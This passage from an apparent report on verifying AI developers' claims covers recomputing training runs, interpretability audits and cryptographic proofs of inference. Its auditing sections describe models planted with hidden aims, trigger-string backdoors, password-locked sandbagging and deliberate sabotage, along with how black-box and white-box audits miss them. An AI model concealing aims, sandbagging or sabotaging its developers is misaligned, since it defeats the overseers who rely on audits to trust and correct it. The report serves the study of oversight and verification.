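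Real chips keep more digits, but they also split long sums into thousands of pieces and add them in an order that depends on the hardware. The resulting differences accumulate over many steps. Many AI programs have a "deterministic" setting that makes one machine repeat its own results exactly, but Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that it does not make two kinds of chip produce the same results.

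Some recent systems allow these differences up to a limit. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses a matching hash to show that nobody altered the saved records, and a repeated calculation that comes within the limit to show that the work was right. The method works with developers' usual chips and software. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights, and bases its limit on differences measured in practice. A cheat small enough to stay within the limit could still pass.

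Other researchers remove the differences by making every chip add in the same order. *Verde* (2025) did this, which added about 60% to the computation for a model with a billion weights. If contractors report different results for the same job, the method is meant to let a referee settle the dispute by having a small segment repeated.

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn then trained an entire language model this way, with 1.6 billion weights. They published its training data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and should get the same result, down to the last bit. Because no difference is allowed, even a single undeclared example would show up, but only if somebody repeats the step that contains it.

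This exactness made training about five times as expensive as an optimized run. Northmoor would pay about $430 million instead of $86 million, which few companies would accept for a leading model. The verifier might do some of the extra work instead. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia's chips exactly on an ordinary processor, according to *ReplayAudit* (2026), so the developer would not have to change how it trains. But matrix multiplication is most of the computation in training, not all of it, and an ordinary processor does it far more slowly than Nvidia's chips.

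### How many records to check

Suppose Northmoor divides its 90-day run into 10,000 stretches of about 13 minutes, each of which costs about $8,600 to repeat. By the same reasoning as for OpenAI's halt drills, if a fraction f of the records is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. The checks would cost about $2.6 million, or 3% of the cost of the original run. The number of checks needed depends very little on the total number of records, so 300 would work almost as well for ten million records as for ten thousand.

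The chance that sampling finds a false record depends heavily on how much of the record is false. If Northmoor slipped undeclared data into just one of the 10,000 stretches, 300 checks would have only a 3% chance of finding it, and reaching a 95% chance would take 9,500 checks. Sampling is therefore good at exposing a run that differs substantially from the declared one, but it would probably miss a backdoor.

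The formula assumes that Northmoor cannot predict which records the verifier will choose. Northmoor should therefore commit to all its records before the draw, and the random numbers should come from a source it does not control. Keeping all the records until the draw could be expensive. If the model has 500 billion weights and each takes two bytes, one checkpoint takes up a terabyte and 10,000 take up ten petabytes. *SciCheck* (2026) saves space by committing to the checkpoints from each pass through the data with a single Merkle root, then keeping only the stretches drawn for checking. Northmoor could do the same once a day and store about 110 checkpoints at a time.

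The check must also be reliable. If it detects a false record only half the time, the chance of catching at least one with 300 checks falls from 95% to about 78%. A check that is too strict will reject honest records. If rounding causes 1% of honest records to fail, 300 checks will produce about three false alarms on average, so a single failure should lead to a closer look rather than an accusation.

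Finally, the list must be complete. If Northmoor trained the model for another week after the last checkpoint on the list, checking the listed records would not reveal it. The verifier would have to notice that the last checkpoint differs from the weights in use.

### From records to claims

Hashed logs are particularly useful for claim C. If the auditor received a hash covering the test report and the approval on March 2, both documents existed by then, so nobody could have written them in April to satisfy a journalist. In the example above, the log would prove a breach, because the manager approved a model that had scored above the limit. A log with a passing score would be weaker evidence, because someone would still have to show that the testers did their work properly and that no other test is missing.

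For claim A, the auditor can compare the hash of the tested weights with the hash of the weights that Northmoor says it is using. If they differ, Northmoor needs to explain why, although even a harmless change of file format would alter the hash. A match does not prove that Northmoor uses those weights to answer customers' questions. *Trusting What You Cannot See* therefore applies recomputation to a model's answers as well as to its training. Customers could keep copies of their own conversations, and the auditor could repeat a random few with the tested weights, as long as Northmoor had also logged the settings and random numbers used for each answer. If Northmoor had been serving a smaller model, many of the answers would probably not match.

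Claim D gains the most from training records. A verified transcript identifies the data, at least in bulk, and the verifier can calculate the computation from it. Training a standard model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. With 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which matches Northmoor's declaration. The company could still understate the total by starting from weights that it had already trained elsewhere. Jia and colleagues therefore require the starting weights either to be random or to come with a training record of their own. The verifier must also see the data, the code and the weights, unless the company can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the calculation was correct without revealing them.

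Training records provide little evidence for claim E, because a company that trains a model in secret will not submit the transcript. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that data centers keep a register of everything their chips do, so that verifiers can check whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden run. Northmoor's transcript covers only the declared run, so it accounts for just 1.8 million of the company's 4.5 million chip-days.

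## What does access to a model's internal workings add?

A verified training record would show Northmoor's auditor how the company made its model, but not what the model learned. To check claim B, that the model lacks a dangerous ability or hidden aim, the auditor has to examine the model itself. Questioning it may not be enough, because two models can give the same answers to every test question and still behave differently on other questions.

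Suppose Northmoor's model helps with weapons only when the prompt contains a certain string of ten lower-case letters. There are 26¹⁰ such strings, about 141 trillion, and an auditor who tried a million a second would need about four and a half years to try them all. A broader trigger, such as any mention of a certain subject, would be easier to find, but the auditor would still have to think of that subject. A model with a narrow secret loyalty can escape detection in black-box audits, according to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026).

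Interpretability research offers another way to examine a model, through its activations. As the model reads a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. Unlike the weights, activations change from one prompt to the next, and they can hold information that doesn't appear in the answer. An auditor with white-box access can record them.

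### Probes

A probe is a small formula that reads one property from an activation. To build one for deception, an auditor collects activations from some honest answers and some deceptive ones. A program then looks for the multipliers w₁, w₂ and so on that best separate the two groups. For a new activation with the numbers h₁ to hₙ, the score is

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b,

where b is a constant and a high score suggests deception.

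A high probe score means that the activation resembles those from the deceptive examples, which may have had something else in common, such as an unusual style. False alarms are also a problem if deception is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 answers, it will flag 95 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged answers will be deceptive. A low score is reassuring only if the examples covered the kind of deception that occurs in the model's answers.

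### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what the auditor thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits activations into parts, called features, without anyone naming them first. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and approximates each activation h as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with most of the a's at zero.

Training penalizes errors in the sum and the use of too many directions at once. A person or an AI model then looks at the texts that activate a direction most strongly and names the direction, for example "AI regulation".

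Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that nothing in this training requires the directions to make sense to people. A feature's name may also describe something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature represents. Researchers can test a name by changing the feature and checking how the output changes. In one experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Using a related tool, they found a "Texas" feature and replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This result is good evidence that the "Texas" name is accurate, but getting it took a great deal of work on a single prompt.

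An auditor who finds a feature for deceiving users still has to check when the model uses it, since a model needs a concept of deception even to summarize a spy novel. The auditor may also find no suspicious feature because the dictionary of features lacks the right one.

### Turning activity into text

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, so an auditor could ask it whether the model is hiding something. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that training one for a model with 8 billion weights took 10 hours on one high-end chip, which would cost about $20 at the rental price used earlier. But *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) mentions a safety test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

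A natural language autoencoder needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two adapted copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a short English description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second rebuild accurately. The researchers scored the result as

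1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error from guessing the mean activation every time).

A perfect method would score 1, and theirs scored 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models.

The tool helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

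The descriptions also contain made-up details. If a text mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king who does not appear in it. An auditor can catch that by reading the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. Šekrst and Geld argue that the training does not prevent such statements, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly.

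*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested methods for detecting whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A simple probe found the information in the activations, but monitors that read the autoencoder's descriptions of those activations recovered little of it. More training may not help, since *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that all its tests improved early in training, but that long training could make some auditing results worse.

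Auditors may not need to describe every token of a long transcript, which takes a lot of compute. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) looked for explanations that revealed a threat, such as a hidden instruction. On three of four datasets, describing 5% of the tokens worked nearly as well as describing them all.

### Four teams and a hidden aim

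To measure how well auditors find hidden aims, researchers need a model that they know has one. In an auditing game, one group plants a hidden aim in a model and another group searches for it without knowing what it is.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the aim of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during reinforcement learning, by exploiting flaws in the grading. They first trained the model on invented documents that described the flaws, then trained it to exploit some of them and to conceal its aim when asked. One symptom was recommending bottled water too often.

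Four teams had three days to look for worrying behavior in a model and identify its cause. Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim behind the behavior. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal its aim, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the aim.

The result favors deep access, but it comes from only four teams. The same three teams had both the weights and the data, so the game can't show which mattered more. The data may also have been unusually helpful, because some of the documents described the flaws that the model exploited. A real company's training data probably wouldn't describe such flaws.

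Later work on the same model helps separate the two. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic gave the task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts and tended to get stuck on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability and data search were both key to success. Anthropic had used this task to develop the agent, so the figures may overstate its ability. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with natural language autoencoders could succeed without the training data. Access to the weights can therefore make up for missing data, at least on this model.

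### Fifty-six models with something to hide

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test than a single planted aim. It includes 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The models were also trained not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

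| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in many varied forms | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words the investigator supplies | 51.6% |
| Changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internal activity, but they require the user to write the start of the model's answers, which public chatbots do not usually allow.

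White-box tools helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it. The success rate fell by about four percentage points when the tools were used on the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. In one easy case, the model criticized AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator found this once in 16 runs with chat alone, 8 times with a sparse autoencoder and 14 times with an activation oracle. No white-box tool helped the investigator discover that another model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise.

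Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often made poor use of good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles. Models with altered activations often produced confessions to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. More capable investigators may do better with the same tools.

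### A game that the auditors lost

Claim B also covers abilities that a model conceals by performing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether auditors could detect it. A red team prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd behaviours, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

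The auditors, a team of three or four people, first had 160 person-hours to study the models with prompts and probes. They accused all three innocent models and missed one of the sandbaggers, so they were right about only one of the five models. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. Training exposed the sandbagger they had missed and raised their score to two out of five, the same score they would have got by accusing every model.

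Probes correctly detected deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but the odd habits also triggered them. Training worked better, as a single correct example of a test question was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbaggers. But training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score afterward did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

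This is more encouraging than the score suggests for an auditor who wants to know whether Northmoor's model can help build a weapon, because the auditor needs to know what the model can do and doesn't have to explain why it did badly before. However, the auditor needs a correct answer to train the model on, and in a weapons test that answer is itself dangerous material. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password may be easier to get around than a model's own decision to underperform.

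### Written reasoning

An auditor can also read a model's chain of thought, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt did to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Such reasoning can reveal a model's hidden goals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who normally works on Anthropic's audits then classified all five models correctly within two hours. In one transcript, a saboteur had written that its "actual hidden goal" was to sabotage Anthropic. The automated agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three, because the clearest evidence got lost among thousands of less serious oddities. The test was easy because nobody had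 trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

Written reasoning is not a full record of how a model reached its answer, and it may be getting less complete. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If Northmoor's model writes down a plan to deceive its users, the auditor has good reason to oppose its release. Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence in favor of release, especially if the model can solve problems without writing out the steps.

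### A change of course at Anthropic

Jack Lindsey's update of December 3, 2026 also announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. The team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks, by breaking a model into parts and describing how they work together. That has proved difficult, and the team now favors research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

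Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). But Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and even if it is right, an auditor would have to understand what many neurons do together before ruling out a hidden aim.

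### Planted aims and natural ones

Nearly all of these success rates come from planted behaviors, which may be easier to find than aims that arise by accident. Researchers usually plant a behavior with brief extra training on one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes only a small part of what a model represents, and that researchers can interpret those changes. An aim that developed over months of ordinary training might be spread much more widely.

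Planted behaviors can also be harder to find than ones that arise by accident. Taylor and colleagues' red team built its models to defeat the auditors, whereas accidental sandbagging might show up in a model's written reasoning. Nobody knows how often auditors would detect aims that arise naturally, and the rate probably varies a great deal.

This makes it hard to say what a clean audit is worth. Suppose Northmoor's auditor starts out thinking that there is a 10% chance of a hidden aim. On AuditBench's hardest models, the investigator succeeded about 22% of the time. If the audit is equally good and never accuses an innocent model, then after it finds nothing the chance of a hidden aim is still

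(0.10 × 0.78) / (0.10 × 0.78 + 0.90) ≈ 8%.

With the 58% success rate of AuditBench's best tool, the chance would fall to about 4.5%. The audit would have to catch about 91% of hidden aims to bring the chance down to 1%.

Auditors could at least measure how often they find planted aims. Northmoor could copy its model, have a separate team plant different behaviors in some of the copies, and include the copies in the audit without telling the auditors which were altered. Finding nothing in the real model would be stronger evidence that it had no hidden aim if the same auditors had found nine of ten planted behaviors. The strength of that evidence would still depend on how closely the planted behaviors resembled an aim that nobody had planted.

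### Access without handing over the weights

Northmoor will be reluctant to send its weights to an auditor, but the auditor can examine them at Northmoor instead. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer's organization to test its safety claims. They have announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

Under such an arrangement, the auditor could write a probe, run it on Northmoor's machines and take away only the scores. The company could also limit how much data leaves the building. Northmoor's weights take up about a terabyte, so if the auditor is allowed to take out one gigabyte, even a dishonest auditor could steal at most 0.1% of them. A gigabyte can still hold hundreds of millions of probe scores.

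The auditor should be wary of using the company's own interpretability tools. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that stopped detecting particular concepts after further training. A company could supply such an oracle to hide something, and a careless company might supply one unknowingly. An auditor could build its own tools on Northmoor's machines, or at least test the company's tools on planted examples first.

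The auditor must also be sure that the audited model is the one customers use. Northmoor could load a harmless version for the audit and a different one for its customers. Comparing the two models' hashes would expose the switch only if the auditor can trust the computer that calculates the hashes. Secure enclaves, which are protected parts of a processor, are one attempt to make that calculation trustworthy.

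## Can a claim be checked without revealing the model or the data?

An auditor with Northmoor's weights, training data and internal documents could check a great deal, but Northmoor has good reasons not to hand them over. The training data may include customers' conversations, and rivals would like to copy the weights and the code. Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because if Northmoor sees the questions in a weapons test, it can train the model to refuse just those questions. In May 2026 the research group FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on this problem. One speaker, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, discussed audits in which the developer keeps its model private and the auditor keeps the tests private, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

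In 2020 Brundage and colleagues listed "privacy-preserving machine learning" among their ten mechanisms. Most of these techniques protect data while people train or use a model, which is different from proving a statement about the model. Northmoor could encrypt every prompt its customers send and still answer with a cheaper model than the one it advertised.

### Using data without reading it

Hospitals that want to train a shared model without pooling their patients' records can use federated learning. A central server sends each hospital the current weights, each hospital trains them on its own records and sends back the changes, and the server averages those changes. The records never leave the hospitals, although someone who sees the changes can sometimes work out parts of them.

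Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. Suppose a customer wants the sum of 5 and 7. The customer adds a secret 40 to the first number and a secret 60 to the second, and sends 45 and 67. The server returns 112, and the customer subtracts 100 to get 12. "Fully" homomorphic encryption also handles multiplication, which is enough to run a language model. But it is very slow, and *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) describes existing systems as "far from practical deployment". Belfort's preview runs a model with 8 billion weights on encrypted prompts, but it serves one user at a time and allows only 513 tokens for the prompt and answer together (Belfort, *Current limitations*).

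In secure multi-party computation, several computers each hold a scrambled share of the data, and no single computer can read it. This is slow too, largely because the computers have to exchange so many messages, according to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026). That paper also presents methods for checking a model's answers that build on such techniques. But on their own, the techniques support claims such as "our staff cannot read your prompts", which is not one of Northmoor's five claims.

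### Differential privacy

A finished model can reveal its training data even if nobody has seen the data. For example, it may complete the first half of a patient's record with the second half. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one record from the result of training. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

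Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In differential privacy, ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually meet this condition by capping each training example's effect on the weights and adding random noise to every update, which tends to make the model less accurate.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana's medical record was in Northmoor's training data. If the model was trained with differential privacy, with ε at 1 and a negligible δ, studying it can raise that estimate to at most e/(1 + e), or 73%. With ε at 0.1 the limit is about 52%, and with ε at 8 it is 99.97%, which is hardly any protection. A company that calls its model "differentially private" without giving ε has told its customers very little. It must also say what counts as one record, because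 if ε is 1 for each document and ten documents are about Ana, the limit rises above 99.99%.

Differential privacy supports only a narrow claim, that the model reveals little about whether any single record was in the data. It does not show that Northmoor had a right to the data or that its staff never read it. Outsiders also cannot tell from the weights whether Northmoor added the noise. They can sometimes refute the claim, for example by training models with the same procedure and correctly telling whether a record was included 90% of the time, when ε allows at most 73%. To confirm the claim, they need evidence about how Northmoor trained the model.

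### Commit, answer, prove, check

A zero-knowledge proof could supply such evidence without exposing the data. Researchers have built systems that prove a model was trained with differential privacy, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). But most progress has been in proving which model produced an answer. For Northmoor, this would take four steps.

1. Northmoor publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights of the tested model.
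2. A customer sends a prompt. Northmoor runs the model and returns the answer.
3. Northmoor repeats the calculation, records the intermediate results, and produces a proof that weights matching the commitment turn this prompt into this answer.
4. The customer's software takes the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. It never needs the weights.

The last step can take much less computation than running the model because a calculation can be far easier to check than to do. Most of a model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a dishonest prover instead gives the second row as (43, 51).

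The verifier picks two random multipliers, say 1 and 3, and applies them to each row of B, which gives 1×5 + 3×6 = 23 and 1×7 + 3×8 = 31. Applying 23 and 31 to the rows of A gives 1×23 + 2×31 = 85 and 3×23 + 4×31 = 193. Applying 1 and 3 to the rows of the true product also gives 85 and 193. The false row gives 1×43 + 3×51 = 196 instead of 193, which exposes the error.

For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes a trillion small multiplications, while this check takes about 300 million. If the verifier draws each multiplier at random from two billion values, a false product has at most a one in two billion chance of passing. The prover must not know the multipliers in advance, so proof systems often calculate them from a hash of everything the prover has already fixed. The prover can then put the proof in one file, which anyone can check later.

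In this small example the verifier sees both tables, but Northmoor's customers must not see the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that gradually leaks them. Each proof reveals a few random pieces of the encoded weights so that the verifier can test them against the commitment. Someone who collected the pieces from about 19,000 proofs could calculate every weight. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public. Zero-knowledge proofs reveal nothing about the weights, however many someone collects within the system's limits.

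### FlashProve

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic and researchers from several universities and companies released FlashProve, an open-source prototype with this property. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two reasons why customers might want it. A service that passes prompts on to various models could secretly substitute a cheaper one, and an attacker could tamper with the answers. Customers can't reliably tell which model wrote an answer from its quality.

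The team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Maverick is a "mixture of experts", meaning that much of it consists of separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. About 17 billion weights are active per token. FlashProve proves only the calculations of the experts that ran, and also proves that the model's routing selected them correctly, without revealing which experts ran.

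Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model's weights, and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A single H100, one of Nvidia's data-center chips, then produces proofs at about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and a customer can check it on an ordinary processor in about 17 seconds using 24 threads, or 21 seconds using one.

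The speed depends on handling requests together. 孙 (2026) reports in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* that one proof alone takes about 58 seconds, but a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds. At the rental price of $2 an hour used earlier, each proof in the batch costs about half a cent. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model and produced a 93.6 GB proof, although it ran on a much smaller machine.

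Producing a proof still takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model for batches of 24, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. These ratios are relative to the time a standard program needs to read the same text. Models take longer to write a token than to read one, so the ratio could be lower for requests with long answers.

### What one proof covers

By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token. It shows that the committed model's top choice after a given 1,024 tokens of text is the token in the answer. The 110 tokens a second are nearly all from that preceding text, so the chip verifies only about one answer token every nine seconds. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 77 minutes.

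FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored answer in one proof, with no measurable loss of speed. But according to Solberg, the setting applies a looser test than checking that each token was the model's top choice. Chatbots usually choose at random among the likely tokens, and FlashProve does not check that choice. It also accepts an answer that someone has cut short as if it were complete.

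Sable covers more of the answer but does not hide the weights. To stop the company from picking convenient random numbers, Sable calculates them partly from a number the customer supplies.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion weights |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
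| One proof covers | The next token, or a whole answer by a looser test | A whole answer, including its random choices and where it stops |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 seconds on one core |
| GPU time to prove, compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times, or about 90 against a faster program |

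Both systems use whole numbers, because the rounding differences that complicate recomputation also hinder an exact proof. The whole-number version is a slightly different model. FlashProve's version of Maverick gave a different most likely next token from the 16-bit original in 6.8% of places on one set of text and 9.4% on another. If Northmoor serves the original and later uses the whole-number version to prove an answer, an honest answer may fail the check. Northmoor could serve the whole-number version instead, but its auditors would then have to test that version.

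FlashProve also proves answers only after sending them. A customer may already have acted on a tampered answer by the time the check fails.

The designers wrote the protocol's main guarantees as proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. However, Pogorelec notes that they do not promise that the technical report, the Lean version and the running code all match. An error in the customer's checking program could let a false proof through. An error in Northmoor's program is more likely to produce proofs that fail, but it could also leak the weights, which would worry Northmoor more.

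### Proving one request in 1,000

Few companies would use 72 times the normal GPU time for every answer, but Northmoor could prove a random sample. Proving one request in 1,000 would add about 7% to its GPU time (72/1,000), or about 9% if the multiple were 94.

Suppose Northmoor handles a million requests a day and therefore proves 1,000 of them. By the formula used earlier for training records, if it secretly sends 0.3% of requests to a cheaper model, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

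1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If it substitutes 0.1% of answers, the chance of detection is 63%, and if it substitutes 1%, the chance is above 99.99%. The proofs for one day would take up about 19 GB, and a single 24-thread processor could check them in under five hours.

These odds are good enough to deter a company that wants to save money, because it would have to substitute far more than 1% of its answers to save much. They offer little protection against an attacker who tampers with one answer to one victim. A small customer checking alone is also poorly protected. With 2,000 requests a month, it would receive about two proofs, and if Northmoor substituted a tenth of its answers, there would be only a 19% chance that those proofs exposed it. Customers would need to pool their results or have an auditor do so for them.

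The calculation also assumes that every substituted answer in the sample fails its check. With proofs of a single token, many would pass, because two models often produce the same token. Suppose Northmoor replaced the tested model with a compressed copy that differed in one token out of ten, roughly as often as the two versions of Maverick differ. Then 1,000 single-token proofs would have a 95% chance of detecting the substitution only if Northmoor substituted at least about 3% of its answers. If genuine answers also failed 7% to 9% of the time because of the number format, the 1,000 checks would produce 70 to 90 false alarms, and a few real substitutions would be hard to tell apart from them. Sampling therefore works much better if the company serves exactly the version it proves and each proof covers the whole answer.

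Northmoor must not be able to predict which requests will be sampled, or it could pass every check by using the tested model for those and the cheaper one for everything else. As with training records, an outside source should draw the sample after the answers are fixed. Customers' own copies would keep Northmoor from changing the answers later. Drawing the sample this late is possible because answers can be proved afterward, although the delay is a drawback for a customer who needs to know at once. Any answer Northmoor says it cannot prove should also count as a failure, because otherwise it could claim to have lost the records of answers that would fail the check.

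An auditor who has the weights can recompute the same 1,000 answers with about 0.1% of GPU time, compared with 7% for proofs, so most of the computation in proofs goes toward keeping the weights hidden from the verifier. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a less demanding method, in which the company commits to a record of each calculation and then reveals random parts of it. On a language model with 7 billion weights, this cut the time needed to produce evidence from minutes to milliseconds, but a verifier who sees only part of a calculation can miss an error in the rest. Secure enclaves also need less computation than proofs, but customers have to trust the chip and its maker.

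### Proofs of training

Checking Claim D, that Northmoor used the stated data and amount of computation, would need a proof of training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* mentions systems that prove individual steps of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long training proofs would take for fourteen language models with up to 13 billion weights. Its experiments timed the separate operations on made-up data and added up the times according to each model's size. They did not prove an actual training run. Participants in the May workshop named evidence about training computation as a direction for future research.

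Even on the optimistic assumption that proofs of training had the same overhead as FlashProve, proving all of Northmoor's $86 million run would cost about $6 billion. Proving only the sample suggested earlier, 300 of its 10,000 stretches, would cost about $186 million, compared with $2.6 million for recomputing them. For now, a verifier of claim D will probably have to see the training records or rely on hardware.

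### Which weights, and which other models?

These proofs are best suited to supporting Claim A, that the model in use is the one that was tested. But a proof only links an answer to a commitment, and someone must still link the commitment to the tests. If Northmoor ran a cheaper model and gave its customers that model's commitment, every proof would pass. Solberg therefore insists that the company must never be the customers' only source for the commitment. Anyone can recalculate it if the weights are public. If they are secret, Northmoor's auditor could demand proofs for a random sample of the test answers and publish the commitment that they match.

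The customer must also see all the text the model received. Companies often place hidden instructions before a customer's prompt, and the proof then applies to the combined text, not to the prompt alone. Northmoor would have to reveal the instructions or leave that part of the answer's origin unproved.

Zero-knowledge proofs can support Claim B, that the model lacks a dangerous ability or hidden aim, only indirectly. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed using them to show that a model with secret weights reached a stated score on a test. Such a proof would stop Northmoor from inventing a good score. According to 孙, Anthropic suggests that a company could also prove how much work a model had done on a task, for instance that it used a million tokens looking for flaws in a piece of software and found none. At FlashProve's speed of about 39 answer tokens a second, proving a million would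 take one chip about seven hours. The software might still have a flaw that the model would have found with a better prompt. Proofs would also be valid for a model with a secret loyalty, because its answers do come from the committed weights.

The proofs also cannot settle claim E, that no undeclared training is taking place, because they show only that the calculations behind the answers took place. Northmoor could prove every answer it gave during the 90 days and still have used some of its 2.7 million unexplained chip-days to train another model. The same limit applies to Anthropic's suggestion that regulators could use the proofs to check whether a company's chips are answering users, if a future rule reserved those chips for that purpose.

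## What can a trusted chip attest?

FlashProve needs about 70 times as much GPU time to prove an answer as the model needs to produce it. Northmoor could avoid most of that computation if a chip signed a statement about the program it was running. But customers would then have to trust the chip and the company that made it.

### From a factory key to a signed report

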